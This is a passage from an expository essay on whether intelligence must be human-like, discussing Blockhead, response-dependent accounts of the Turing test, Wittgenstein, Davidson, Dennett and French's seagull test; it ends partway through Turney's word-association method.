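An obvious reply is that nobody could ever build such a machine. McDermott allowed the judge 500 characters at a turn, using mostly the 10,000 commonest words, and estimated that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks. The observable universe has room for only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubes with sides of one Planck length, a distance far smaller than any particle, so even the first set of branches would not fit. For fifty exchanges he put the whole tree at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. (His own figures multiply to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but either number is hopeless.)

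Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, instead calculated how long a test a memorising machine could pass. English at normal speaking speed carries about 17 bits of information a second. Call this rate b. There are then about 2ᵇᵗ different conversations lasting t seconds, and a store of N bits cannot hold more than N of them, even at one bit each. So the longest possible test is

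t = log₂(N) / b.

If every Planck-sized cube in the universe stored a bit, the machine could keep up a conversation for about 37 seconds. But no signal travels faster than light, so most of that store would be too far away to consult in time, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. With a store one mile in radius and a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, the machine would last less than six seconds. Better technology would help very little, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000.

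Whether this answers Block depends on which claim one wants to defend. He was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a single coherent counterexample can refute, however impractical it is. He even suggested that the machine might fit inside a head in a universe where matter was infinitely divisible. The lookup machine does not refute the weaker claim that whatever passes a long test in the actual world is intelligent. Shieber's calculation supports that claim, since a machine that keeps up a conversation for five minutes cannot be relying on memorised conversations alone.

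In his main argument, McDermott doubts that we know the table would be unintelligent if it existed. Suppose that scientists one day write an intelligent program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by working out some of its answers in advance and storing them, and an automatic procedure could in principle continue until only a table remained. If we credited the original program with thoughts, McDermott sees no good reason to deny them to the table.

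Block could reply that a pupil who reads the answer to 7 × 8 off a printed table isn't multiplying, even if a calculating machine produced the table. McDermott thinks this sort of comparison is mistaken, because we should compare a person with the whole table and not with the trivial program that searches it. He may be right, but intuitions about a table larger than the universe don't deserve much trust, including the intuition that it would be stupid.

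### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

Proudfoot responds to Blockhead with the remark that introduced Turing's chess game in 1948. Turing wrote that "our own state of mind and training" affect how far we regard something as intelligent as much as its own properties do. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, we are not much tempted to call it intelligent. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. For this reason Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept, in contrast to mathematical ones. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, points out that the contrast involves knowledge as well as feelings, since a judge's training is a matter of what the judge knows.

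Turing's view is close to Desmond and Haslam's idea that we call a thing intelligent when its success surprises us, but he added that there must also seem to be a plan. We can't predict how a die will fall, but we don't call it intelligent, because there seems to be no plan behind the result. In the 1952 broadcast, he said that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard what it does as "unimaginative donkey-work". This helps explain why he wanted no experts on the jury.

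Philosophers today would call such a concept response-dependent. Wheeler gives a general schema. Take a property F, a thing x, a kind of observer O and a set of conditions C. The concept of F is response-dependent if the following is true a priori, meaning that we can know it without investigating the world:

x has F if and only if observers of kind O, in conditions C, judge that it does.

For the concept of red, O might be a person with normal eyesight and C ordinary daylight. We have to specify both without making the formula trivially true. If O is "anyone who is always right about what is red", the formula is true of every colour and we learn nothing from it.

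Proudfoot uses Turing's rules to fill in the schema. On her reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average judge, in an unrestricted imitation game, in the actual world. An average judge is not an expert on machines, and in an unrestricted game the judge may talk about anything. The words "in the actual world" exclude Blockhead, Block's hypothetical machine that uses stored conversations, because it could pass only in some other universe. Block later conceded that the stored conversations are "too vast to exist". Proudfoot writes "if" rather than "if and only if" because Turing's test gives only a sufficient condition for intelligence.

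Her best argument is that this reading explains the game's form. If Turing had thought that intelligence was simply a matter of behaviour, he could have set the machine a series of tasks and marked the answers, without deception, a human rival or a judge whose mistakes decide the result. If he had thought of behaviour as a clue to inner processes, he would eventually have wanted to look inside, but he raised no objection when Newman remarked in 1952 that the test did not allow anyone to "go behind the scenes".

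Some evidence counts against her view. Turing also compared his game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Examiners usually assume that the student's understanding, or lack of it, exists before they ask their first question and doesn't depend on whether they are impressed.

### If the judges are fooled

Wheeler agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent. His objection is that a concept can depend on our responses in two ways, and that Proudfoot has attributed the wrong one to Turing. (She thinks it anachronistic to ask which he had in mind.)

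In what Wheeler calls the transparency model, having a property is just producing the right response in the right observers. If red works like this, an object that looks red to normal people in daylight is red, and no discovery about its surface could show otherwise. In the reference-fixing model, our responses only pick out a property, which scientists may then investigate. People first recognised water by its look, feel and taste. Chemists later found that it was H₂O, and we now go by the chemistry when appearances conflict with it.

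Appearances can then mislead in two directions. Fool's gold looks like gold but is a different substance. Wheeler also borrows an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, who imagined a sample of H₂O in Siberia that never looks or feels like water to anyone, but which is still water on the reference-fixing model.

Any machine that wins the imitation game has fooled the judge about whether it is a person, but the two models differ on whether it could also have fooled the judge about its intelligence. Under the transparency model, it could not, because a machine that appears intelligent to suitable judges in suitable conditions is intelligent. What an engineer later finds inside the machine is irrelevant, and the engineer could challenge the verdict only by arguing that the judges or the conditions were unsuitable. Under the reference-fixing model, the verdict is provisional. We should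 withdraw it if the machine turns out to lack the kind of processing that our word "intelligent" refers to, just as a jeweller would stop calling a nugget gold after finding that it was pyrite.

Even a simple program can fool a human judge. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Block recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, reports that speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper largely dismissed the test. Ball thinks the trouble is that people see minds in mindless things with very little prompting.

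A defender of the transparency model can say that the secretary's reaction doesn't count, because she wasn't trying to find out whether the program was intelligent. It would be harder to dismiss the verdict of a suspicious judge who questioned a program with better tricks for an hour and was still fooled. Block thought it silly that whether a machine thinks should depend on how gullible its judges are.

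The defender might instead require judges who know how the machine works, and who would presumably reject the lookup table. But Turing kept experts off the jury because he thought that knowing how a machine works makes people less willing to call it intelligent, whatever it does. Everyone agrees that daylight is better than candlelight for judging colours, but people disagree about whether this knowledge improves or distorts judgments of intelligence. Under the transparency model, we cannot settle this by checking whose verdicts are correct, because the verdicts are supposed to determine what is correct.

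Wheeler thinks the reference-fixing model also fits Turing's views better. Turing clearly believed that people who refuse on principle to admit a rival to the human intellect are mistaken, and Wheeler supposes Turing would have said the same of an expert who dismisses every machine because he knows how it works. On the transparency model, the expert's only mistake is to disagree with people who know less than he does.

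Wheeler also sees a danger of circularity. We can explain being red in terms of red sensations, because a person can have a red sensation without being red. But it takes intelligence to judge that something is intelligent, so the transparency model explains intelligence in terms of a judgment that already involves it. Wheeler presents this as a threat to the model, not a refutation. The problem seems less serious if the aim is only to identify which things are intelligent, since a wine competition can use good tasters to pick out good wines.

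The reference-fixing model is harder to apply to intelligence than to water, because chemists had plenty of water to analyse but nearly all the undisputed samples of intelligence are people. Wheeler suggests that the underlying property is a computational profile, meaning a way of processing information that could occur in many different materials. If scientists based a very detailed profile on human brains, only things that worked much as we do could be intelligent. Human-likeness would again be a requirement, but it would apply to inner workings, as in Maudlin's objection to crediting language models with intelligence, and a creature could meet it while behaving very strangely. A profile general enough to include Block's Martians would contain little that is specifically human. Block doubted that a single kind of processing underlies all intelligent behaviour, and if he is right, there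 may be no single profile to find.

### Human judges, unhuman things

On both models, human responses help to determine what counts as intelligent. This doesn't imply that intelligent things must be like human beings. Tomatoes can be red because of the way they look to us in daylight, even though they don't resemble people.

The view that intelligence depends on human judges doesn't imply that intelligent things must be human-like unless suitable judges go by resemblance to people. The research on prototypes suggests that they sometimes do, but judges can also go by other signs. In 1948 Turing mentioned behaviour that we can't easily predict and the appearance of a plan, and neither is peculiar to human beings.

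In the imitation game, the judge has to say which player is the human being, so the machine is tested on how closely it resembles a person. As Wheeler reads Proudfoot's criterion, a machine "appears intelligent" when it misleads the judge at least as often as the man does in the original game. A judge might spot the machine at once and still be deeply impressed by its reasoning, but the machine would have failed.

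Asking judges which player is the machine has some merit, since they cannot mark a machine down for being a machine while they don't know which player it is. Block considered asking them instead whether each player is as intelligent as an average person. He thought they might still reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style, and he pointed out that this test would define intelligence in terms of judgments about intelligence.

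The visitor from another planet would lose Turing's conversational game as soon as it answered the judge's greeting with a list of temperatures. That loss would not show whether the visitor was intelligent. It might do better in the chess game of 1948, if it was willing to play badly enough to pass for the human player, because the judge would learn nothing about its manners or interests from its moves.

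The visitor's hosts on Earth are in a better position than either of those judges, because they have read its proofs and watched it carry out a plan over several years. Most of them would probably call it intelligent, and none would mistake it for a person. On the transparency model, they are right if they are suitable judges. On the reference-fixing model, they would also want to know how the visitor arrives at its proofs. If it works them out itself, their verdict stands. If colleagues at home are sending them by radio, the hosts should credit the colleagues.

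But suppose people found the visitor so irritating that nobody, however well placed, ever called it intelligent. On the transparency model, if these people were the suitable judges and the schema's "only if" held as well as its "if", the visitor would not be intelligent, however many theorems it proved. On the reference-fixing model, it might be intelligent even though everyone on Earth failed to recognise it, like the water in Siberia.

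## Wittgenstein and Davidson on what can be said to think

The philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson would both have been uneasy about an intelligence that nobody could recognise. Wittgenstein wrote that an "inner process" needs "outward criteria". Davidson thought that others must be able to interpret what a speaker says, because a language exists to be understood. Each argued from such a premise that a thing can think only if it is like us in some respect.

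Wittgenstein and Davidson wrote more about thinking and feeling than about intelligence. But if intelligence requires thinking, it also requires whatever thinking requires. Their arguments would support the constitutive claim if they require behaviour with human style, habits and mistakes, but not if they require only behaviour that makes sense.

### Wittgenstein's two remarks

In section 281 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imaginary critic asks whether he is saying that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein replies that we can ascribe sensation, sight, hearing or consciousness only to living people and to "what resembles (behaves like) a living human being". He applies the same restriction to lacking these abilities (being blind, deaf or unconscious), so we can't call a stone blind just because it can't see.

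In section 360, Wittgenstein considers the protest that a machine surely can't think. He denies that this is an empirical statement, one that observation could support or refute. He says that we say only "of a human being and what is like one" that it thinks. He adds, as Cassou-Noguès quotes him in *Phobic Postcards*, that we say it "of dolls and no doubt of spirits too".

Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, discuss an earlier version of this idea in the *Blue Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated in the 1930s. He said that someone a hundred years earlier might have asked whether a machine could liquefy a gas, and the only difficulty would have been that nobody had yet built such a machine. But the sentence "A machine thinks" seemed to him somehow nonsensical, as though one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour.

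### Criteria and symptoms

These remarks rest on a distinction between criteria and symptoms. A symptom, in Wittgenstein's sense, is something that experience has shown to go with a condition, while a criterion entitles us, by the meaning of a word, to say that the condition is present. Techio's *Seeing Souls* quotes an example from Peter Hacker, a leading interpreter of Wittgenstein. If a man has a prescription for painkillers, we can infer that he is probably in pain, because we know why doctors write prescriptions. If he is writhing and groaning after an injury, we don't need to infer anything. A child can know what "pain" means without ever having heard of prescriptions, but not without seeing a connection between groaning and pain.

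Criteria can mislead us, since a man who seems to be in pain may be an actor. Hacker holds that special circumstances can defeat a criterion, but that it gives certainty when they don't. Someone can also feel pain without showing it. *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024) considers a patient paralysed by curare before surgery, who may be in pain without moving. It concludes that pain requires only the logical possibility of pain-behaviour, meaning that it must make sense to suppose the patient showing pain. Wittgenstein was therefore not a behaviourist, since behaviourists think that being in pain is nothing more than behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways.

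The argument begins with how anyone could learn such words. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* (2012) collects the main passages. In one, Wittgenstein imagines people who show no outward signs of pain. Nobody could teach a child the word "toothache", because nobody could tell when she had one. A very clever child might invent a name for the sensation, but she couldn't explain it to anyone, and she could check her later uses only against her own impression that they were right. So words for mental life need criteria that other people can observe.

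We learn those criteria from human beings. A toddler falls and cries, and adults comfort her and teach her words, until she says "it hurts" instead of crying. Wittgenstein offers this as one way words may come to refer to sensations. If we then apply the words to something that isn't a person, its behaviour has to give us a basis for doing so. Wittgenstein asks us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, which seems no easier than ascribing sensations to a number. But when we look at a wriggling fly, he says, pain "seems able to get a foothold here".

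If this is right, behaving like a human being is part of what makes words such as "pain" and "think" apply to something, not just evidence that it has a mind. This is very close to the constitutive claim.

But people often learn a word from one kind of thing and then apply it to very different ones. Children learn "heavy" by lifting toys and chairs, and astronomers use it of stars. Wittgenstein had an answer to this sort of objection. Knowing what it means to say that it is five o'clock here doesn't tell us what it means to say so of the sun, because we tell the time by the sun's position in our sky. Calling a star heavy is different, because astronomers can work out its mass. So to apply a word to a new case, we need something that would count for or against applying it. This is a weaker demand than resemblance to the original cases, since a star is not much like a chair.

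### Can a machine calculate?

Hacker defends Wittgenstein's conclusion in his essay *Men, minds and machines* (1990). He holds that a wide range of expressions apply literally, or primarily, only to human beings and to creatures that behave like them. He observes that the English word "mind" has to do with the will as well as the intellect. To have a mind to do something is to be inclined to do it, and to have half a mind to do it is to be sorely tempted. A machine has only the purposes its designers gave it. So Hacker puts the verbs in quotation marks when he writes that chess machines can "beat" masters and that computers can "calculate".

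Hacker (2019), in *Wittgenstein*, says that no scientific discovery can resolve a philosophical question, any more than a discovery in physics can resolve a question in mathematics. If "think" belongs with wanting, hesitating and being tempted, then making a computer faster doesn't bring it any closer to thinking.

The quotation marks are hard to justify from ordinary usage. *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* points out that most people would deny that a pocket calculator thinks, yet everyone says that it adds, subtracts and multiplies. If calculating is a kind of thinking, our usage is inconsistent. The essay also notes the irony that philosophers used to deny minds to animals because animals can't do things like arithmetic, while many now deny minds to machines, which can do arithmetic, because they lack the emotions and senses that we share with animals.

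Cassou-Noguès gives a more Wittgensteinian account of how the confusion starts. Some verbs apply to both people and other things: a fish swims, a machine runs, a robot walks. We dislike irregular grammar, so we try to extend "think" and "feel" in the same way, and end up asking questions that make no sense. But languages change, and a grammatical mistake may become ordinary usage. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

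Livengood and Sytsma tested the prediction with a small survey. They asked separate groups of native English speakers whether a machine, a computer or a robot could think. For a machine, 17 of 65 people (26%) said yes, compared with 27 of 75 (36%) for a computer and 27 of 56 (48%) for a robot. Yet nearly everyone agreed that computers are machines, and everyone agreed that robots are. Only the difference between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant.

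Perhaps the word "robot" makes people imagine something with arms and a face. If so, the results fit Wittgenstein's view, since people would be more willing to say that something thinks if it resembles a person. Livengood and Sytsma suggest instead that people are used to hearing "computer" and "robot" in discussions of intelligence. Either way, a sizeable minority did not find the idea of a thinking machine absurd, even before today's chatbots. Hacker could reply that people can say yes to a bare question without having a real use for the word, and Livengood and Sytsma agree that asking so directly may not be very illuminating. But Wittgenstein's "we only say" is at least partly a description of how people talk, and some people talk differently.

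### Which likenesses count

Wittgenstein doesn't say in either remark which similarities to us matter or how many a thing needs. A fly has little in common with us except that it struggles. A doll has a face but does nothing, and a spirit has no body.

*‘Only of a Living Human Being’* (2021) describes a television programme in which a threatened giant squid looked unmistakably afraid, although its body is very unlike ours. The essay argues that a viewer just sees the squid fleeing in fear, and that there is no more fundamental description of what it did, such as a list of its movements, from which the viewer works out that it was afraid.

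That is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands a checklist of likenesses, but it weakens the case for the constitutive claim. If the squid resembles a frightened person in that both are fleeing in fear, then the fear is part of the resemblance, and viewers are not using the resemblance to find out whether the squid is afraid. Similarly, anything that thinks trivially resembles us in that it thinks.

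Section 281 is also mostly about sensation and consciousness, which may be a special case. Pain has natural bodily expressions, such as wincing and crying out, so we understandably hesitate to ascribe it to something that has none. Long division has no natural expression, and we judge that a pupil can do it because she gets the answers right, can show her steps and corrects a mistake when someone points it out, all of which a creature without a face could do too.

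Research that Livengood and Sytsma cite suggests that people treat pain and seeing differently. They are generally unwilling to say that a simple robot with hard metal parts feels pain, but become mildly willing if its "hands" are soft and fleshy. They generally say that a simple robot sees, even without soft hands.

A further question is whether human-like behaviour would be enough. Wittgenstein remarks that we don't say of a parrot or a gramophone that it talks to itself, though both can produce human speech. Techio notes that one can avoid treating the replicants in the film *Blade Runner* (1982) as human, even though the behaviour of these bioengineered beings meets every criterion. Wittgenstein thought one could even try this with people. He suggests that if you tell yourself the children in the street are mere automata, either the words will become empty or you will have an uncanny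 feeling. He concluded that we have an attitude towards a friend rather than an opinion that he has a soul, and that our opinions about whether he is in pain or pretending depend on this attitude.

### Davidson on making sense of others

In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson developed an argument that starts from what it takes to have a belief. The argument does not depend on how we learned our words.

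Having one belief requires having many related ones. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* gives the example of a woman who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer. We would say this of her only if we thought she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside them, that the desk is bigger than the drawer, and much else. Without beliefs like these, we would have no reason to say she was thinking of a gun.

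We find out what people believe by interpreting them. Davidson imagined an interpreter who shares no language or culture with the speakers she meets. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she hears Germans say "Schnee ist weiss!" while pointing at fresh snow, and she infers that they accept this sentence because the snow is white. But whether they accept it depends both on what they believe and on what it means. If they had mistaken the snow for salt, they might be saying that salt is white. At the start the interpreter knows neither what they believe nor what their sentences mean, and she seems to need one to discover the other.

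Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that speakers are largely rational and that most of their beliefs about their surroundings are true. She can then work out what a sentence means from the conditions in which they accept it. She needs this assumption because if we could find no reason in what something says and does, we would have no ground for thinking that it had beliefs. Davidson called irrationality a "perturbation of reason", since we can recognise a foolish belief only against a background of sensible ones.

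Being rational is different from being human-like, but the two are easy to confuse because people are the only creatures whose speech anyone has interpreted in detail. A famous experiment helps show the difference. Psychologists show people four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, and explain that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must turn over as few cards as they can to check the rule that a vowel always has an odd number behind it. Many college students turn over E and 5, but the right choice is E and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule.

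Some psychologists have concluded from results like this that human beings aren't rational. Ludwig replies that the experimenters can identify the mistake only because they already take the students to be largely reasonable people who have understood the task and are trying to do it. The mistake matters for the constitutive claim because it is human-like behavior that Davidson's argument doesn't require. People typically turn over the 5, but a creature that always chose E and 4 would be at least as easy to interpret.

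Davidson said that in practice an interpreter has to find others rational by her own standards. Ludwig explains that she should adjust for differences in position and interests, so this isn't anthropocentric in the sense of requiring them to share her outlook. He also separates three versions of the assumption about true beliefs: that other speakers mostly agree with the interpreter, that most of the sentences they accept are true, and that most of their beliefs about their surroundings are true. Ludwig argues that only the third helps the interpreter, because it lets her find out what a belief is about by looking at the world. The Germans have to be right about the snow. If she is right about it too, they will agree with her, but they needn't be like her in any other way.

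The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that we can imagine people who find our hard inferences easy and vice versa, so there is no set of inferences that every thinker must accept. Ludwig doubts that this story is coherent. To make our hard inferences, these people would need our concepts, but we wouldn't credit someone with the concept of "and" if she couldn't see that "it is cold and wet" implies "it is wet". If Ludwig is right, anyone who shares our concepts must also share some of our simple steps of reasoning, though this falls far short of sharing our habits.

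Ludwig is less convinced by Davidson's reason for assuming that speakers are mostly right, which relies on the idea that any interpreter could, in principle, come to understand any speaker from public evidence. Ludwig thinks a language can work without meeting that condition, as long as those with similar beliefs and powers of expression can understand it. Having the same kind of body and mind as other people helps us a great deal in understanding them. We would lack that help with a creature from another planet, but our difficulty in understanding it would not show that it had nothing to say.

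### Whether thought needs language

In "Rational Animals", Davidson extended the argument beyond creatures that speak. According to Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011), Davidson argued there that a creature has beliefs and desires if and only if it can speak and interpret other speakers. *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, connects it with Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects his master to beat him tomorrow.

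One of Davidson's arguments is based on the idea that beliefs come in networks. Suppose a dog called Rover chases a cat and ends up barking at an oak tree. We say he thinks the cat went up the tree, but we could equally say he thinks a furry animal with whiskers went up the oak, and nothing he does will show which is right. He would also need many other beliefs about cats and trees, and we have no idea how to tell whether he has them. Ludwig answers that some descriptions clearly don't fit, such as Rover thinking the cat has turned into an acorn. We can describe Rover's belief by the whole class of sentences that fit equally well, much as we can give one temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

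Davidson put more weight on an argument about the concept of belief. He thought a creature can't have beliefs unless it understands that beliefs can be false. In his example, someone surprised to find no coin in her pocket learns both that the pocket is empty and that she was wrong. Davidson then argued that a creature could get the idea of being wrong only from communication, by comparing its own responses to the world with someone else's. Ludwig sees no reason why communication should be the only source, since a creature that corrects its past beliefs when it meets new evidence has just as much use for the idea of error.

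Young children pose a problem for this argument. Some psychologists think that children who can already talk go through a stage when they can't recognise that they have ever had a false belief. In a well-known test, a child opens a sweet box, finds pencils in it, and then says she had thought all along that there were pencils inside. Ludwig points out that if these psychologists are right, such children have language and thoughts but can't be surprised in Davidson's sense.

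Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, bases her main objection on research into children and animals. She argues that "the concept of belief" could mean the full understanding of belief that psychologists test for in children, merely a grasp of the difference between how things are and how they seem, or something in between, an ability to attribute mental states to others. On each reading, she argues, at least one of Davidson's premises is false. Roughly, a creature doesn't seem to need the demanding concept to have beliefs, and it doesn't seem to need language to have an undemanding one. The premises are all true only if the meaning changes partway through the argument, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. She warns that new work by the psychologist Susan Carey casts doubt on the interpretation of some of this evidence.

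Roskies also thinks that Davidson's method should have led him to a different conclusion. Davidson attributes beliefs by looking for the most coherent interpretation of what someone does, and he wouldn't deny that a person who kept silent had beliefs. Animals also give us plenty of behavior to interpret. Studies of how they search for food, for example, find that their choices are often close to the best possible. Even if language is the best evidence of belief, Roskies sees no reason to exclude other kinds. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, but people can have either one without the other.

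Davidson was more tentative than his reputation suggests. He wrote that his points about networks of belief suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". He also admitted that he didn't know how to show that the idea of objective truth has to come from communication. So on a more cautious reading of his essays, he never showed that animals without language can't think, only that we could never confirm that they do, because their behaviour will always fit too many explanations, including some that don't mention beliefs.

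If the cautious reading leaves us in permanent doubt about Rover, it should leave us in doubt about other people as well, because Davidson accepted that speech, too, always allows more than one interpretation. The reading also fits badly with what Roskies calls interpretationism, the view that a creature has beliefs in virtue of being interpretable as having them. Interpretationism leaves little room for thoughts that no interpreter could ever confirm.

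### Dennett's intentional strategy

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a similar view but did not require language. He described a strategy for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to notice, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to be something whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way.

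Ludwig illustrates the strategy with a lunch appointment. Someone who knows that a colleague intends to meet a friend at the faculty club at noon tomorrow can easily predict where her body will be then, but would fail if they tried to predict it from physics.

With the colleague, or with Rover, we have no practical alternative to talking about beliefs. We could also predict a thermostat by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it to be warmer, but we can predict it just as well from its wiring, so talk of beliefs gains us almost nothing. This difference is a reply to the obvious objection that the view attributes beliefs too readily.

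Dennett's strategy uses human habits only to correct predictions. If the colleague is always ten minutes late, we adjust the prediction. We would adjust differently for a creature with other habits, and it would count as having beliefs as long as the predictions kept working.

### Interpreting the visitor

The visitor from another planet, who proves theorems and answers greetings with a list of temperatures, is a better subject for Davidson's interpreter than it may seem. People say "Fine, thanks" whether they are fine or not, so the interpreter learns little from the reply. A creature that reliably reports the temperature of each object in the room gives her many true sentences, each of which she can check with a thermometer.

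She may never learn why the visitor spends a week arranging gravel, but the principle of charity allows for interests that we don't share. She can leave that one activity unexplained when the visitor's repairs, proofs and plan to go home all make sense together. The visitor habitually forgets which of two people it met first, and she can identify this as a lapse because it remembers so much else. If she could make sense of nothing it did, she would have no grounds for attributing beliefs to it.

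Wittgenstein's remarks give a more mixed result. If the visitor fills a gap in a proof when a mathematician points it out, and tries another metal when the first one cracks, we are entitled to say that it is reasoning. Hacker's point about machines doesn't apply to the visitor, since nobody designed it to want to go home. But if it lost a limb and calmly went on reporting temperatures, we wouldn't know whether to say that it was in pain. This uncertainty about its feelings wouldn't cast doubt on its engineering.

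Dennett holds that the visitor has beliefs as long as we can predict its behavior by attributing beliefs to it. Anyone who knows that it wants to leave and that its ship needs titanium can guess where it will go next.

The three philosophers disagree more sharply about a second visitor, which lands, repairs its ship and leaves, and has never communicated with anybody, even its own kind. Dennett would credit it with beliefs, and Roskies probably would too. Davidson's stronger argument would deny that it has thoughts, while the cautious reading would leave the question permanently open. Even the stronger argument would exclude the visitor because it has never communicated, not because it is strange. Two others of its kind could meet Davidson's requirement by using flashes of coloured light to communicate about something like gravel.

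## The objection from flight: testing for likeness to the known example

Wittgenstein and Davidson both drew their conclusions about thinking from the way people understand one another. They had little choice, because nobody has ever discussed a thought at length with anything except a person. But drawing on people alone invites the main objection to the constitutive claim, that it confuses intelligence with its best-known example. French made this objection in 1990 with a story about flying.

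### The seagull test

The inhabitants of a large Nordic island know of no flying animals except seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. One suggests moving through the air, and the other tosses a pebble into the sea to show that things that don't fly can do that too. They also reject staying up for a while, because clouds, smoke and children's balloons do that, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both but can't fly.

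So they give up on a definition and agree on a test. Seagulls are the only things they are certain can fly, so they will certify that a machine flies if they can't tell it from a seagull. They suspect beaks and feathers don't matter, so they follow the gull and the machine only on radar, but they may run any experiment they like. If someone objects that a gull's habit of dipping in flight has nothing to do with flying, they reply that they want to be certain, and that a machine that fails the test may still be able to fly.

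Bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats, beetles, hummingbirds and albatrosses. Perhaps only gulls from that island would pass. French concluded that the islanders are testing for flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull", and that Turing's imitation game similarly tests for intelligence as humans practise it.

The two philosophers never say anything false about flying. They know, as Turing did about his own test, that failing doesn't prove the ability is missing, so their test is just useless to someone who has built a helicopter. The constitutive claim is more like a third islander saying that flying just is moving through the air as gulls do, so a bat isn't flying however long it stays up. That islander would be wrong, and according to the objection, we would make the same mistake if we denied that the visitor from another planet was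 intelligent on the grounds that it answers greetings with a list of temperatures. French's review *The Turing Test: the first 50 years* (2000) credits Millar with an early version of this point. Millar thought we should let computers or Martians show their intelligence through behaviour that suits their own aims.

French still accepted that a machine able to pass the Turing test would be intelligent. This is consistent with the story, since anything that moves through the air exactly as a gull does is flying. He disputed Turing's prediction that people would soon be able to build such a machine.

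French later illustrated both points with another invented test, in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000). A committee of sports professors certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Critics worry that someone might do it by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. Everyone now agrees that whoever passes must be strong, but nobody will ever pass, so the committee learns nothing about who is stronger than whom.

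### Rating "Flugblogs"

French argued that a machine would fail because people spend their lives building up unconscious associations between ideas, and a judge can detect these by typing ordinary questions. He assumed that the judge and the human player come from the same culture, and that the judge may put her questions to other members of that culture before the game.

One method uses the time people take to recognise words. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The judge measures such times in a sample of people, gives the two players the same task, and decides that the player whose times are closer to the average is the human. To pass, a machine would need roughly the right strength of association between every pair of ideas. It would even have to link the steps in baking a cake in the order people usually do them.

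A critic might object that recognition times have nothing to do with intelligence, so French offered questions that seem fairer. These involve rating, from 0 to 10, how good "Flugblogs" is as a name for a breakfast cereal, or for air-filled bags worn on the feet to walk on water, and how good "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star.

Most English speakers would agree that "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal. French thought this was because "flug" reminds people of "ugly", "thug" and "ugh", while "blogs" reminds them of "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" also sounds like "ugly", but as a teddy bear's name it brings to mind "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling, and these associations outweigh the bad one. No dictionary contains these words, and a programmer could never list the answers in advance because a judge could make up a practically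 unlimited number of words.

If the critic also objects to made-up words, the judge can use familiar ones and ask how good dry leaves are as hiding places, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. Hiding isn't part of the definition of a leaf, but anyone who has crawled under a pile of leaves sees the connection. The judge could also ask how funny a joke is, or how well a line of poetry works, as Turing's judge did when discussing a sonnet.

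The critic can't ban every question that draws on a person's web of associations and still test intelligence. A judge who asked only for the capital of France or the number of sides of a triangle would learn little about anyone's intelligence. She would want to know whether the players can sort things into categories and see analogies, and French argued that these abilities depend on the same web of associations. Shoes are not food, for example, but they might start to look like it to someone who hadn't eaten for ten days.

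Bodies affect the associations too. French imagined someone just like us except that his eyes are on his knees. Long trousers, bicycles and crowded corridors would mean something different to him, and a judge could detect this from his typed answers, though nobody thinks the position of a person's eyes matters to intelligence. French concluded that we can't repair the imitation game by removing the questions that depend on being human, because too few worthwhile questions would remain.

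If French is right about this, the judge cannot separate the questions, but she could still change how she marks the answers. French's test counts only their likeness to human answers. A player who called Flugblogs a splendid name for a cereal, and explained that "flug" means "crisp" in its language, would score badly on that measure but well on good sense.

### Turney's reply

The computer scientist Peter Turney agreed with French that the imitation game is too human-centred and that an alien intellect would inevitably fail it. But he denied that a machine needs a human life to answer French's questions. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), he tried to get the answers from a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages.

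His program relied on the idea that related words tend to appear near each other. If p(x) is the probability that a word x appears on a page, one measure of how strongly x and y go together is

log₂ [ p(x and y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ].

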